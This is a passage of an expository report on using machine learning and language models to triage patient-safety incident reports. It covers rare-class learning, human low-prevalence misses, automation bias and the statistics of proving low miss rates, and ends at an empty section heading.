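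Automation can make grading more consistent, which helps particularly when comparing one year with the next. Some people therefore see disagreement as a reason to automate, since a model would replace the different standards of 26 employees with a single one. Liang and Gong hoped that automatic grading would reduce subjective judgement. But a consistent standard can still be wrong, and a model trained on biased grades will apply the same bias to every report.

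In the Canadian results, ranking by the reporter's own grade put only 21 percent of the committee's high-severity cases in the top 200. The English NHS grades come from a different system, but they also start with the person recording the incident, so the count of 7,737 serious incidents is best treated as rough.

### Why rare cases are hard to learn from

A model that learns from past reports to recognize serious cases has few examples to learn from when those cases are rare. Evans, Anastasiou and colleagues (2020), in *Automated classification of primary care patient safety incident report content and severity*, trained an older type of classifier on reports from England and Wales. Of the 12,010 reports with a severity grade, 210 described severe harm and 309 described a death.

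The classifier got 64 percent of the grades right. It recognised 73 percent of the deaths but only 21 percent of the severe cases (44 of 210), and it graded 65 of the severe cases as low harm or none. This failure barely affects the overall figure. If the classifier had never used the "severe" grade, it would still have been right 64 percent of the time.

For the same reason, ordinary training works poorly for rare classes. It adjusts a model to reduce average error, and getting a 1 percent class right barely lowers that average. Developers can compensate by making errors on rare cases count for more, as Beidler and colleagues did, by discarding many of the minor reports, or by generating artificial serious ones. Chen and colleagues tried such remedies on models that sorted reports into classes, but got a better result with a model trained to rank reports against each other, which made the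 large number of minor reports matter less. The ranking model placed 77 percent of high-severity reports in the top 200, compared with 63 percent for the best classifying model.

Rare cases are hardest for a classifier to learn when their definition also depends on judgement. In the data that Evans and colleagues used, deaths were nearly as rare as severe harm, but the classifier found them more than three times as often. A likely reason is that reports of a death use a few recognisable words, while the line between severe and moderate harm is a matter of judgement. The classifier labelled 88 of the 210 severe-harm cases as moderate.

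When classes have too few reports, researchers often merge them. *Automatic Incident Triage in Radiation Oncology Incident Learning System* had too few reports at each of four severity levels, so it combined them into low and high. Merging gives a model more examples of each class, but it also makes severe cases appear more common and hides how the model handles the very worst ones. Newer models have helped somewhat. In *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety* (2025), a retrained language model outperformed an earlier kind of neural network, particularly on rare classes.

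Reliable examples of minor incidents are also scarcer than they seem. Jedwab, Hoon and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Suitability of Low-Severity Rating Hospital Incident Reports for Machine Learning* that hospitals seldom examine reports graded as low severity because there are so many. Most of the "minor" labels in a hospital's archive are therefore initial ratings that nobody has checked.

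### Language models that need no training examples

A general-purpose language model can grade a report from written instructions alone, which researchers call zero-shot use. This seems to avoid the scarcity problem, because the model doesn't need many past disasters to learn from.

The most favourable evidence comes from *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 5,074 invented incident descriptions and Minnesota's rules on which adverse events hospitals must report to the state. The models had to decide whether each event was reportable, which is a legal question, though closely related to severity. They could query a simulated records system and answer "uncertain" where the rules contradicted each other or didn't cover the event.

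Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 95.3 percent correct overall. It got 98.6 percent of the complete reports right and 92.4 percent of those from which the researchers had removed a decisive fact. On cases that the rules left ambiguous, it scored 65.4 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 7.8 percent. The usual mistake was to call an ambiguous event reportable, which GPT-5 did 72 percent of the time. Han and colleagues worry that such over-reporting would swamp safety managers. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, over-reporting is the less harmful mistake, but a model that marked such cases as uncertain would be more useful than one that made either mistake.

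These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on real reports. Han and colleagues built each description from an explicit set of conditions that fixed the right answer in advance, which removed most of the disagreement that occurs in real grading. The mix of cases also reflects the structure of the rules rather than how often such events happen. Even if Gemini had 98.6 percent sensitivity and specificity on real reports, its positive predictive value at the NHS prevalence would be about 43 percent.

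The results are weaker on real reports. In *Expert Validation of Large Language Model Triage Predictions*, Gardner, Siddiqui and colleagues had a 120-billion-parameter model grade 96 radiation-oncology incident forms from 2024 and 2025 without showing it examples. Three medical physicists reviewed the grades, and a grade was accepted if at least two agreed with it. They accepted 66 percent of the severity grades. For the effect on the patient's radiation dose, they accepted 93 percent of the "low" grades but only 33 percent of the "high" ones. "High" was the top grade, so the rejected ones were presumably too high, which is consistent with the tendency towards false alarms in Minnesota's case. However, the physicists' agreement with one another about the severity grades was indistinguishable from chance, so the 66 percent is little evidence of whether the model's grades were right.

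The MIT project tested eight general-purpose models on its ten incidents. Several agreed with the experts' consensus on harm severity at least as well as the two experts had agreed with each other. However, agreement between the experts was low, at 0.31, and the comparison was uneven because the models were compared with a consensus reached after discussion, while each expert was compared with the other's first opinion. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny.

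Whether a model loses accuracy without training examples seems to depend on how closely the categories follow plain language. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compared models with and without such training on classifying political attacks by type. It reports F1 scores, which combine sensitivity and positive predictive value and run from 0 to 1. For bombings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.95 without examples, and a small model trained on past cases scored 0.96. For attacks that human coders had filed as "unknown", the models without examples scored between 0.03 and 0.09, and the trained model scored 0.65. The word "bombing" makes clear which attacks belong in that category, but a model could learn the coders' convention for "unknown" only from their decisions.

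Severity grades also depend a good deal on convention. Road crashes are an example closer to incident review. *CrashSage* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to separate crashes with serious or fatal injuries from the rest. *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) reports that it outperformed GPT-4o when GPT-4o was given no examples. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

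Adding a few graded examples to a model's instructions does not reliably improve its judgments. In *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026), models sorted traffic situations into normal, warning and hazard. Examples raised the score of Google's small Gemma 2 model from 0.66 to 0.73 but lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.79 to 0.68.

Writing the convention down may work better. MIT also tested the eight models on a different scale, the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and four agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts as much as the experts agreed with each other. The researchers wrote and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

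None of these studies compares a model trained on graded reports with a general-purpose model on real incident reports of which 1 percent are serious. For privacy reasons, Chen and colleagues could not send their reports to a commercial model. For now, the evidence favors training a ranking model if a hospital has thousands of carefully graded reports. A hospital with few serious cases has little choice but to try a general-purpose model with detailed written criteria. This avoids the need for training examples, but the number of false alarms still depends on how common serious cases are, and the hospital still needs reliably graded serious cases to measure how many the model misses.

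## How human reviewers perform when serious cases are rare

People who read incident reports miss serious cases too, and they probably miss a larger share when serious cases are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The effect lowers the standard a machine must meet to match the people it would replace. It also makes people worse at checking a machine, because a good system's errors are rare.

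### Why people miss rare targets

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search displays for a target. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

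Wolfe and another psychologist, Van Wert, proposed that the effect occurs because people both adopt a stricter criterion for saying "yes" and stop searching too early.

The stricter criterion is partly reasonable. When serious reports are rare, most reports that contain a warning sign can still be minor, as with the flags in the NHS example, so a reviewer who calls such a report minor will usually be right. But where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, the reviewer should flag the report anyway.

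Some of the evidence that people stop searching early comes from eye tracking. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects when targets were rare. They also took longer to reach the target and more often failed to recognise it after looking straight at it.

### Mammograms slipped into normal work

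Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in radiologists' ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the screening work of 14 hospital radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session lasting about three hours.

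| | Normal work (about 1% with cancer) | Laboratory session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in normal work. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. All 15 cancers were therefore visible in the images.

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but its direction is consistent with a stricter criterion for flagging cases. A stricter criterion alone would probably have reduced false alarms further. Under the standard model of such decisions, radiologists who could tell cancers from healthy cases as well as those in the laboratory, but were strict enough to miss 30 percent of cancers, would flag only about 10 percent of healthy cases. This suggests that the radiologists also searched less thoroughly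 at work, though the evidence is weak because there were only 50 healthy cases.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. A radiologist who flags a mammogram in the clinic calls a woman back for tests, while a flag in the laboratory has no such consequence, so readers there may have been more willing to flag. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reply that readers should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real. They add that an experiment varying only prevalence would be impractical, because radiologists would notice if half their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1 percent prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal images. Prevalence probably explains much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

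### How far this applies to written reports

These experiments used images, and reading a report differs from searching a picture. The stricter criterion still seems likely to carry over to reports, because it concerns how much evidence a person wants before saying "yes". A reviewer who has read 99 minor reports has reason to expect the next one to be minor, just as a radiologist who has seen many normal scans expects another normal one.

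Early stopping may take a different form in report review. A reviewer can easily read a report to the end, whereas a search of an image has no obvious end. But judging a report often requires information that isn't in it, such as whether earlier reports describe the same fault or what nearly happened. A reviewer who expects a minor event may not look for that information. In the MRI case, that reviewer might record a damaged scanner and never ask how close the cylinder came to the technician.

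Reviewers of written reports will therefore probably miss a larger share of serious cases when these are rare, but the rate may differ from the 30 percent found in mammography. An organisation could measure its own rate by planting reports of known severity, much as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe planted mammograms.

### What a machine aid changes

A screening system changes how common serious cases are among the reports people read. In the NHS example, the hypothetical screen raised prevalence from about 1 percent to almost 9 percent among flagged reports and lowered it to one in 850 among the rest. If reviewers behaved like the people in Wolfe's experiment, the share of serious cases they missed would be roughly half as large among flagged reports as in the original stream, and larger among unflagged reports than in the original stream. Asking people to reread everything the system passed over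 would therefore be a weak and labor-intensive safeguard.

An aid can also show people its result for each case, and Kunar tested whether the timing matters. In each of two experiments, 20 participants with no training in reading mammograms searched 1,000 images under each timing, and 100 of the images contained a cancer. Red boxes imitated the marks of detection software. Of the 100 cancers, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had none. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

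| When the boxes appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: with the image | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: after a first answer, if the person asked | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: with the image | 29% | no significant difference |
| Experiment 2: after a first answer, every time | 21% | no significant difference |

People missed the fewest cancers when they were always shown the boxes after giving a first answer. Those who could choose whether to see the boxes missed more, probably because they asked for them on only 34 percent of images.

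Wrong cues led to more errors in every arrangement. People missed more cancers when the box was missing or in the wrong place than when it was right, and a box on a healthy image made them more likely to report a cancer. Answering before seeing the box reduced the misses caused by misplaced boxes, but it also made people more likely to dismiss correct ones. When the box was right, people missed 11 percent of cancers if they answered first and 6 percent if they saw the box from the start.

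Some of the benefit of answering first may come from how answers were scored. Participants said only whether a cancer was present, without pointing to it. If a box surrounded healthy tissue in an image that had a cancer elsewhere, a person who trusted the box would have answered correctly. Second answers took about half a second on average, compared with 1.25 seconds for first answers, so people were probably not searching again. This scoring problem matters less in incident review, where an investigation opened for the wrong reason may still find the real fault.

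Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested written messages beside the image, which are closer to what a screening model gives a reviewer. They varied the messages' wording and frequency rather than their timing. The messages correctly flagged 20 of 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of 270 healthy images. Some of the 152 participants saw messages only on flagged images, while others also saw an all-clear on every other image.

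People missed more cancers when every image carried a message. They missed the fewest when suspicious images were marked "Cancer Present" and the others had no message. False alarms did not differ significantly. An explicit all-clear may discourage people from looking carefully, so a system that marks only suspicious reports may be safer than one that labels every report serious or minor. But the experiments had no group without messages, so they do not show whether any version was better than no aid.

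### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for three possible causes. For conditions the AI tended to get wrong, they made the right decision 62 percent of the time without AI and 50 percent of the time when they saw its predictions.

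The researchers also tried hiding the doubtful predictions and displaying a message that the model deferred to the clinician. This partly restored accuracy, but clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This is a problem for confidence thresholds, which send uncertain cases to people on the assumption that people will decide them as well as they would have alone.

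Physicians have also followed wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Because the researchers planted the errors, the trial does not show how often a current model gives bad advice.

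Other evidence suggests that automation bias is a smaller problem. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification and could change it after seeing AI advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9 percent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also did this and found much weaker bias than the rest. Five of the nine relied on online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Incident reviewers are experts doing their own work, so results from online workers probably overstate their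 bias, but the two trials with clinicians show that expertise doesn't remove it.

These trials also contain far more wrong advice than a good system would give. If a system were wrong in 10 percent of cases and accuracy fell by 12 points in those cases, as it did in Jabbour's study, the average loss would be 1.2 points. A gain of about 1.3 points on the other cases would offset that loss. But a screening system's errors may be concentrated among serious cases. The Canadian ranking model left 23 percent of high-severity reports outside its top 200, and automation bias could make a reviewer less likely to catch them.

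### Bainbridge's argument and the evidence on lost skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating industrial control can make the operators' remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which are mostly routine, and leave people the rest, chiefly watching the system and taking over when it fails. The situations they take over are therefore unusual and difficult. Handling them requires skills that operators used to maintain by doing the work that is now automated, and watching the machine doesn't provide the same practice. People are also poor at staying alert for events that seldom happen. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the most investment in operator training.

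The low-prevalence effect suggests that people may catch a smaller share of an automated system's errors as the system becomes more reliable. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, a person checking its decisions is looking for one error in a hundred, and improving the system makes errors even rarer. The total number of uncaught errors can still fall, but an organisation shouldn't assume that human checking will be as effective on a good system as on a poor one.

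Whether reviewers lose practice depends on which cases the system handles. If it closes plainly minor reports, reviewers see more serious ones per hour, so they may get more practice at judging them. But they could lose familiarity with ordinary events, which helps them recognise unusual ones. If the system also scores the serious reports and people only approve its scores, Bainbridge's argument applies more directly, because reviewers no longer practise scoring.

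Direct evidence of skill loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers compared only procedures done without AI, from the three months before and the three months after AI entered routine use. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of procedures before and 22.4 percent after. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

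*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
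|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced group improved while using AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, its later results were about the same as at the start. Neither group showed a lasting gain or loss.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they did the unassisted ones, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian results are also too imprecise to exclude a loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval extends to a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

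The evidence for lasting skill loss is therefore weak, but a temporary loss could still matter. An organisation that uses AI every day may need its reviewers to work unaided during an outage, when they would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors. Regularly scoring some reports without the system would give reviewers some practice and show whether their performance was slipping.

### Planted cases and practice with feedback

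Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review methods such as showing people which areas they hadn't searched, splitting the display into parts and making people wait before answering. None of these removed the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people which item most resembled a target did remove the effect, but it returned when they then had to say whether that item was a target. Reviewers might therefore do better by ranking a batch of reports and investigating a fixed number from the top than by judging each report separately, although nobody in these experiments ranked reports.

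There is better evidence for planting test cases. Many airports use software that projects a fictitious weapon into X-ray images of real baggage and then tells the screener that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* gives three purposes: making threats more common, providing feedback and measuring performance. In one study that Donnelly and colleagues cite, the prevalence of planted threats was 4 percent. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the software, compared with airports that had not. The benefit is hard for outsiders to assess because the software's performance data are classified.

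Becker's experiments tested whether planted cases help people find real ones. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes, with 50 planted targets scattered through the real trials. In the eye-tracking experiment, detection of real targets rose from 68 to 76 percent. But when students searched for both T and O and only one of the letters was planted, they became no better at finding the other. In another experiment, planting targets helped even without feedback, though only for the letter planted often.

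Planting serious reports in incident review can raise prevalence substantially with little extra reading. If 10 of 1,000 reports are serious, adding 100 planted serious reports raises prevalence from 1 to 10 percent and increases the reading by a tenth. In Wolfe's experiment, the same increase in prevalence nearly halved the miss rate. Planted reports would also reveal errors like those at Tuscaloosa, where supervisors could not see which reports the manager had wrongly rejected. The organisation would have to withdraw each planted report before anyone acted on it.

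The main weakness of planted reports is that the next serious incident may not resemble any of them. A hospital that planted only medication errors might make its reviewers better at finding those without helping them notice a loose gas cylinder in the MRI room. The planted reports should cover many kinds of event, including close calls, although Becker's results suggest that each kind must appear fairly often to help.

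Short bursts of practice avoid putting false reports into a live system. A reviewer could score a few dozen old reports, half of them serious, and see the right answer after each. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that, of seven manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried, only this one increased detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms, which suggests that it made people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognizing one. Becker and colleagues later found that bursts helped with no rise in false alarms, but false alarms in their task were so rare that a change would have been hard to detect. Even if bursts only make reviewers more willing to flag reports, they are useful wherever a miss does much more harm than an unnecessary second look.

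An organisation can also test people before choosing them as reviewers. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found that accuracy when targets were common correlated at 0.67 with accuracy when they were rare. If that holds for incident reports, a short test containing many serious cases could identify people likely to do well when such cases are rare.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

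Planted cases and practice address the low-prevalence effect. Reviewers can limit automation bias by recording a severity score before seeing the system's score. Kunar's second experiment supports this order, and US rules already require radiologists to read a mammogram before turning on detection software. The order may have a drawback. In an eye-tracking study that Kunar cites, people searched less of the image at first when they expected software to check it afterwards.

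Reading the case before seeing the software's advice may not be enough to protect reviewers from wrong advice. Jabbour's clinicians read each case before seeing the AI's predictions but did not commit to an answer, and wrong predictions still lowered their accuracy. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* committed to an answer first and seldom adopted wrong advice, though they often rejected good advice as well. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but together with Kunar's results, these findings support recording an answer before seeing the advice. Kunar suggests sending cases to a third party when the software marks something after the first reading, which would help prevent people from dismissing good advice.

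Warnings beside the advice can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the judgements of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating would help less if all the models made the same mistake.

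Reviewers should also be able to overrule the system easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. A form that lets reviewers accept the machine's score with one click but requires a written reason for changing it would discourage corrections in the same way.

Having reviewers record a score before they see the machine's saves no reading time, because they still do the whole review. This is hard to justify for hundreds of thousands of mostly minor reports. It suits the smaller number of cases where an error matters far more than an hour of a reviewer's time and the machine is meant to catch what the reviewer missed.

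## Testing an automated reviewer when serious incidents are few

Before an organisation lets a system dismiss reports without human review, it needs to know how many serious ones the system will miss. It can test this by giving the system reports that people have already judged serious and counting the misses. But a hospital with only 20 such reports a year will learn little about the miss rate, even if the system catches all 20.

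### The rule of three

Suppose a system misses a share p of serious cases, and its results on different cases are independent. The probability that it catches all of n cases is (1 − p)^n. Even after a clean result, p could be above zero, so testers ask how high it could be before a clean result becomes implausible. By convention, they set that point at a probability of 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

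Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an automated reviewer misses none of n serious cases, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate at about 3/n. A reviewer that misses none of 20 cases in a year could therefore still have a miss rate of about 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 cases with no misses, or 15 years at 20 cases a year.

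Many good systems would fail that test. A system that misses 0.5 percent of serious cases, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 without a miss. After one miss, it needs 473 cases in total to show the same thing.

Showing that a machine beats a person by one percentage point takes far more cases. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of serious cases will miss 30 out of 300 on average, but chance alone will often move that count by five or more, or nearly two percentage points. The machine's count varies in the same way, so 300 cases are too few to reliably detect a true difference of one point. Halving this random variation takes four times as many cases.

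| What the test must show | Serious cases needed | Years at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10%, with no misses | 29 | 1.5 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with no misses | about 300 | 15 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with one miss | 473 | 24 |
| Miss rate below 0.1%, with no misses | about 3,000 | 150 |
| Machine (misses 10%) beats people (miss 30%) | about 60 | 3 |
| Machine (misses 9%) beats people (miss 10%) | about 13,500 | 675 |

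The last two rows assume that the machine and the people judge the same cases and err independently, and that testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the machine also missed half of the cases that the people missed, the last row would fall to about 7,000 cases, which would still take 350 years to collect.

### The case against relying on tests alone

The same arithmetic applies in aviation, where reliability targets are much stricter. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. On average, it would run for more than a million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

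Engineers can also fix faults as they find them and extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. When Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program, the model predicted that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failure can rule that out. Developers who retrain a reviewing system after a miss therefore cannot simply continue the count of cases it passed before retraining.

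Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that someone with no prior opinion about a program, after seeing it run for 1,000 hours without failure, should give it only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. By the same reasoning, a system that has caught 300 serious incidents in a row has about an even chance of catching the next 300.

Incident review doesn't need one-in-a-billion reliability, but it has so few serious cases to test with that even a modest target can be impossible to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. An automated reviewer seems to fit this exception because it can read years of reports in a short time, but testers must also establish whether each answer is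 right, which often takes longer than running the test. For serious incidents, checking the answers requires reliably graded reports, which a hospital may not have.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt then is whether the test and its answer key can be trusted. They also say that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, and they reject the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

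### Adding evidence from before the test

One reply to this argument is that testers usually start with some information. They may know how developers built the system, what simpler checks surround it and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible miss rates, and updates it after each test case. Littlewood and Strigini favoured this approach in 1993 but doubted that anyone could justify a strong enough prior.

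A complete prior also contains assumptions that nobody can defend, and these matter most when there are few failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to self-driving cars. By the rule of three, a car would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was as safe as a human driver. Under conservative Bayesian inference, it would need only 69 million if the assessor was already 90 percent confident that it was 100 times safer than a human driver, but 476 million if the assessor was 10 percent confident.

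The same method works for misses. Suppose testers are confident to degree θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is below some higher rate p. The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a miss rate of exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n clean cases, Bayes' rule gives

confidence that the rate is below p = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Let p be 1 percent and ε be 0.1 percent. Testers who start out 90 percent confident reach 95 percent after 83 clean cases, or about four years at 20 a year. Those who start at 50 percent need 326 cases, and those who start at 10 percent need 569. Prior evidence can therefore save a decade of testing, but only if it justifies starting at 90 percent.

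For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A screening system could have a fixed rule that sends a person every report mentioning a death or a particular piece of equipment. Such a rule is easy to check, but it supports confidence only for the kinds of event its designers listed.

An earlier version's record is weaker evidence of a new version's reliability than it looks. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the worst case. If the old system fails 1 percent of the time and an assessor is 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, the new one's expected failure rate could be as high as 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11 percent. Most of that comes from the 10 percent chance that the new system is worse, since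 in the worst case it would then fail every time. Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is better will be overoptimistic if they use the old system's reliability distribution as the prior for the new one.

The method also has limits. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim, so assessors must work out the worst case again when the claim changes. They also cite findings that small departures from independence between tests can matter a lot. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), when the prior evidence is weak and tests may be correlated, more failure-free runs can lower the confidence a cautious assessor should have.

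Serious incident reports are often correlated. If 300 reports describe only 30 distinct faults, with ten similar reports of each, a system may get all ten reports of a fault right or all ten wrong. The test then provides about as much evidence as 30 independent cases, and the upper bound on the miss rate is almost 10 percent.

### Substitutes for new serious cases

Since waiting 15 years is impractical, organisations look for other cases to test on. Past reports are the quickest source. A hospital can leave its latest reports out of training and then run the system on them. EPRI's guide says this test gives only weak assurance of future performance.

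Archived records can make a test misleading because they contain information nobody had at the time. Staff add to a record as it moves from submission to closure, so a system may recognise a serious incident from a note that an investigator wrote weeks later. It will then score well on the archive but fail on new reports. The developers at Utility G, another company in the guide, found it hard to establish what staff had known when they made each decision, because the timing varied between records. Past mistakes also affect the test, since a serious report that reviewers dismissed counts as minor.

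Reusing the archive to test successive versions makes it more likely that a flawed one will pass by chance. A system that misses 1 percent of serious cases has a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 300 such cases without a miss. If developers try 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. They should therefore keep some cases for a single final test.

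Hospitals can also get more cases by pooling them. Fifteen hospitals with 20 serious incidents each could collect 300 in a year. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability depends on its environment and can vary considerably between users. The radiation-oncology model, for example, did little better than chance on another source's reports. Suppose a system misses 10 percent of serious cases at one of the 15 hospitals and none elsewhere. Its pooled miss rate is 0.7 percent, which meets a 1 percent target even though the rate at that one hospital is ten times the target. Because pooled results can hide a failure like this, each hospital still needs some test of its own.

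A vendor's list of successful installations also gives only limited assurance about the next one. For someone with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of another success after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After success at ten hospitals, the chance of failure at the eleventh is still one in twelve, even if all the hospitals are alike.

Near misses are more common than harmful events, and an automated reviewer should catch the dangerous ones anyway, so they make useful tests. But a system could do well on either kind and badly on the other, because reports of harm often contain words such as "died" or "transferred to intensive care", while a near-miss report may only imply what could have happened. Testers should therefore report separately how often the system misses each kind. Near misses also enter the archive only if somebody noticed the danger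 and described it, so the test may leave out less obvious ones.

A person or a language model can write any number of synthetic incident reports with known answers. If a system catches all of 30,000 invented serious incidents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01 percent on its miss rate, but only for invented incidents of that kind. These reports are written to describe a serious event, so they tend to include the decisive detail, which a tired nurse may leave out of a real report. They also cannot cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. Littlewood and Strigini regard artificial stress tests of software as more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability, and the same is probably true of synthetic reports. For example, testers could delete the sentence saying that the oxygen cylinder flew past the technician and see whether the system asks for more information or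 calls the event minor.

A silent trial avoids most of these problems. The system scores real reports as they arrive, but the reviewers don't see its scores and its decisions have no effect. The cases are current, and the system has only the information that reviewers have. But serious cases still arrive at 20 a year. Comparing the system's decisions with the reviewers' also reveals only disagreements, so a serious report that both dismiss looks like a success. Only a separate review or a later accident would reveal the mistake.

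EPRI recommends a trial in which reviewers see the system's recommendations, and Utility G ran one for at least a year. EPRI's guide suggests measuring accuracy by recording which recommendations reviewers change. This method overestimates accuracy if automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong recommendations. A hospital could first measure the system's errors while hiding its recommendations from reviewers, then show the recommendations to learn how reviewers use them.

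### How many dismissed reports to re-read

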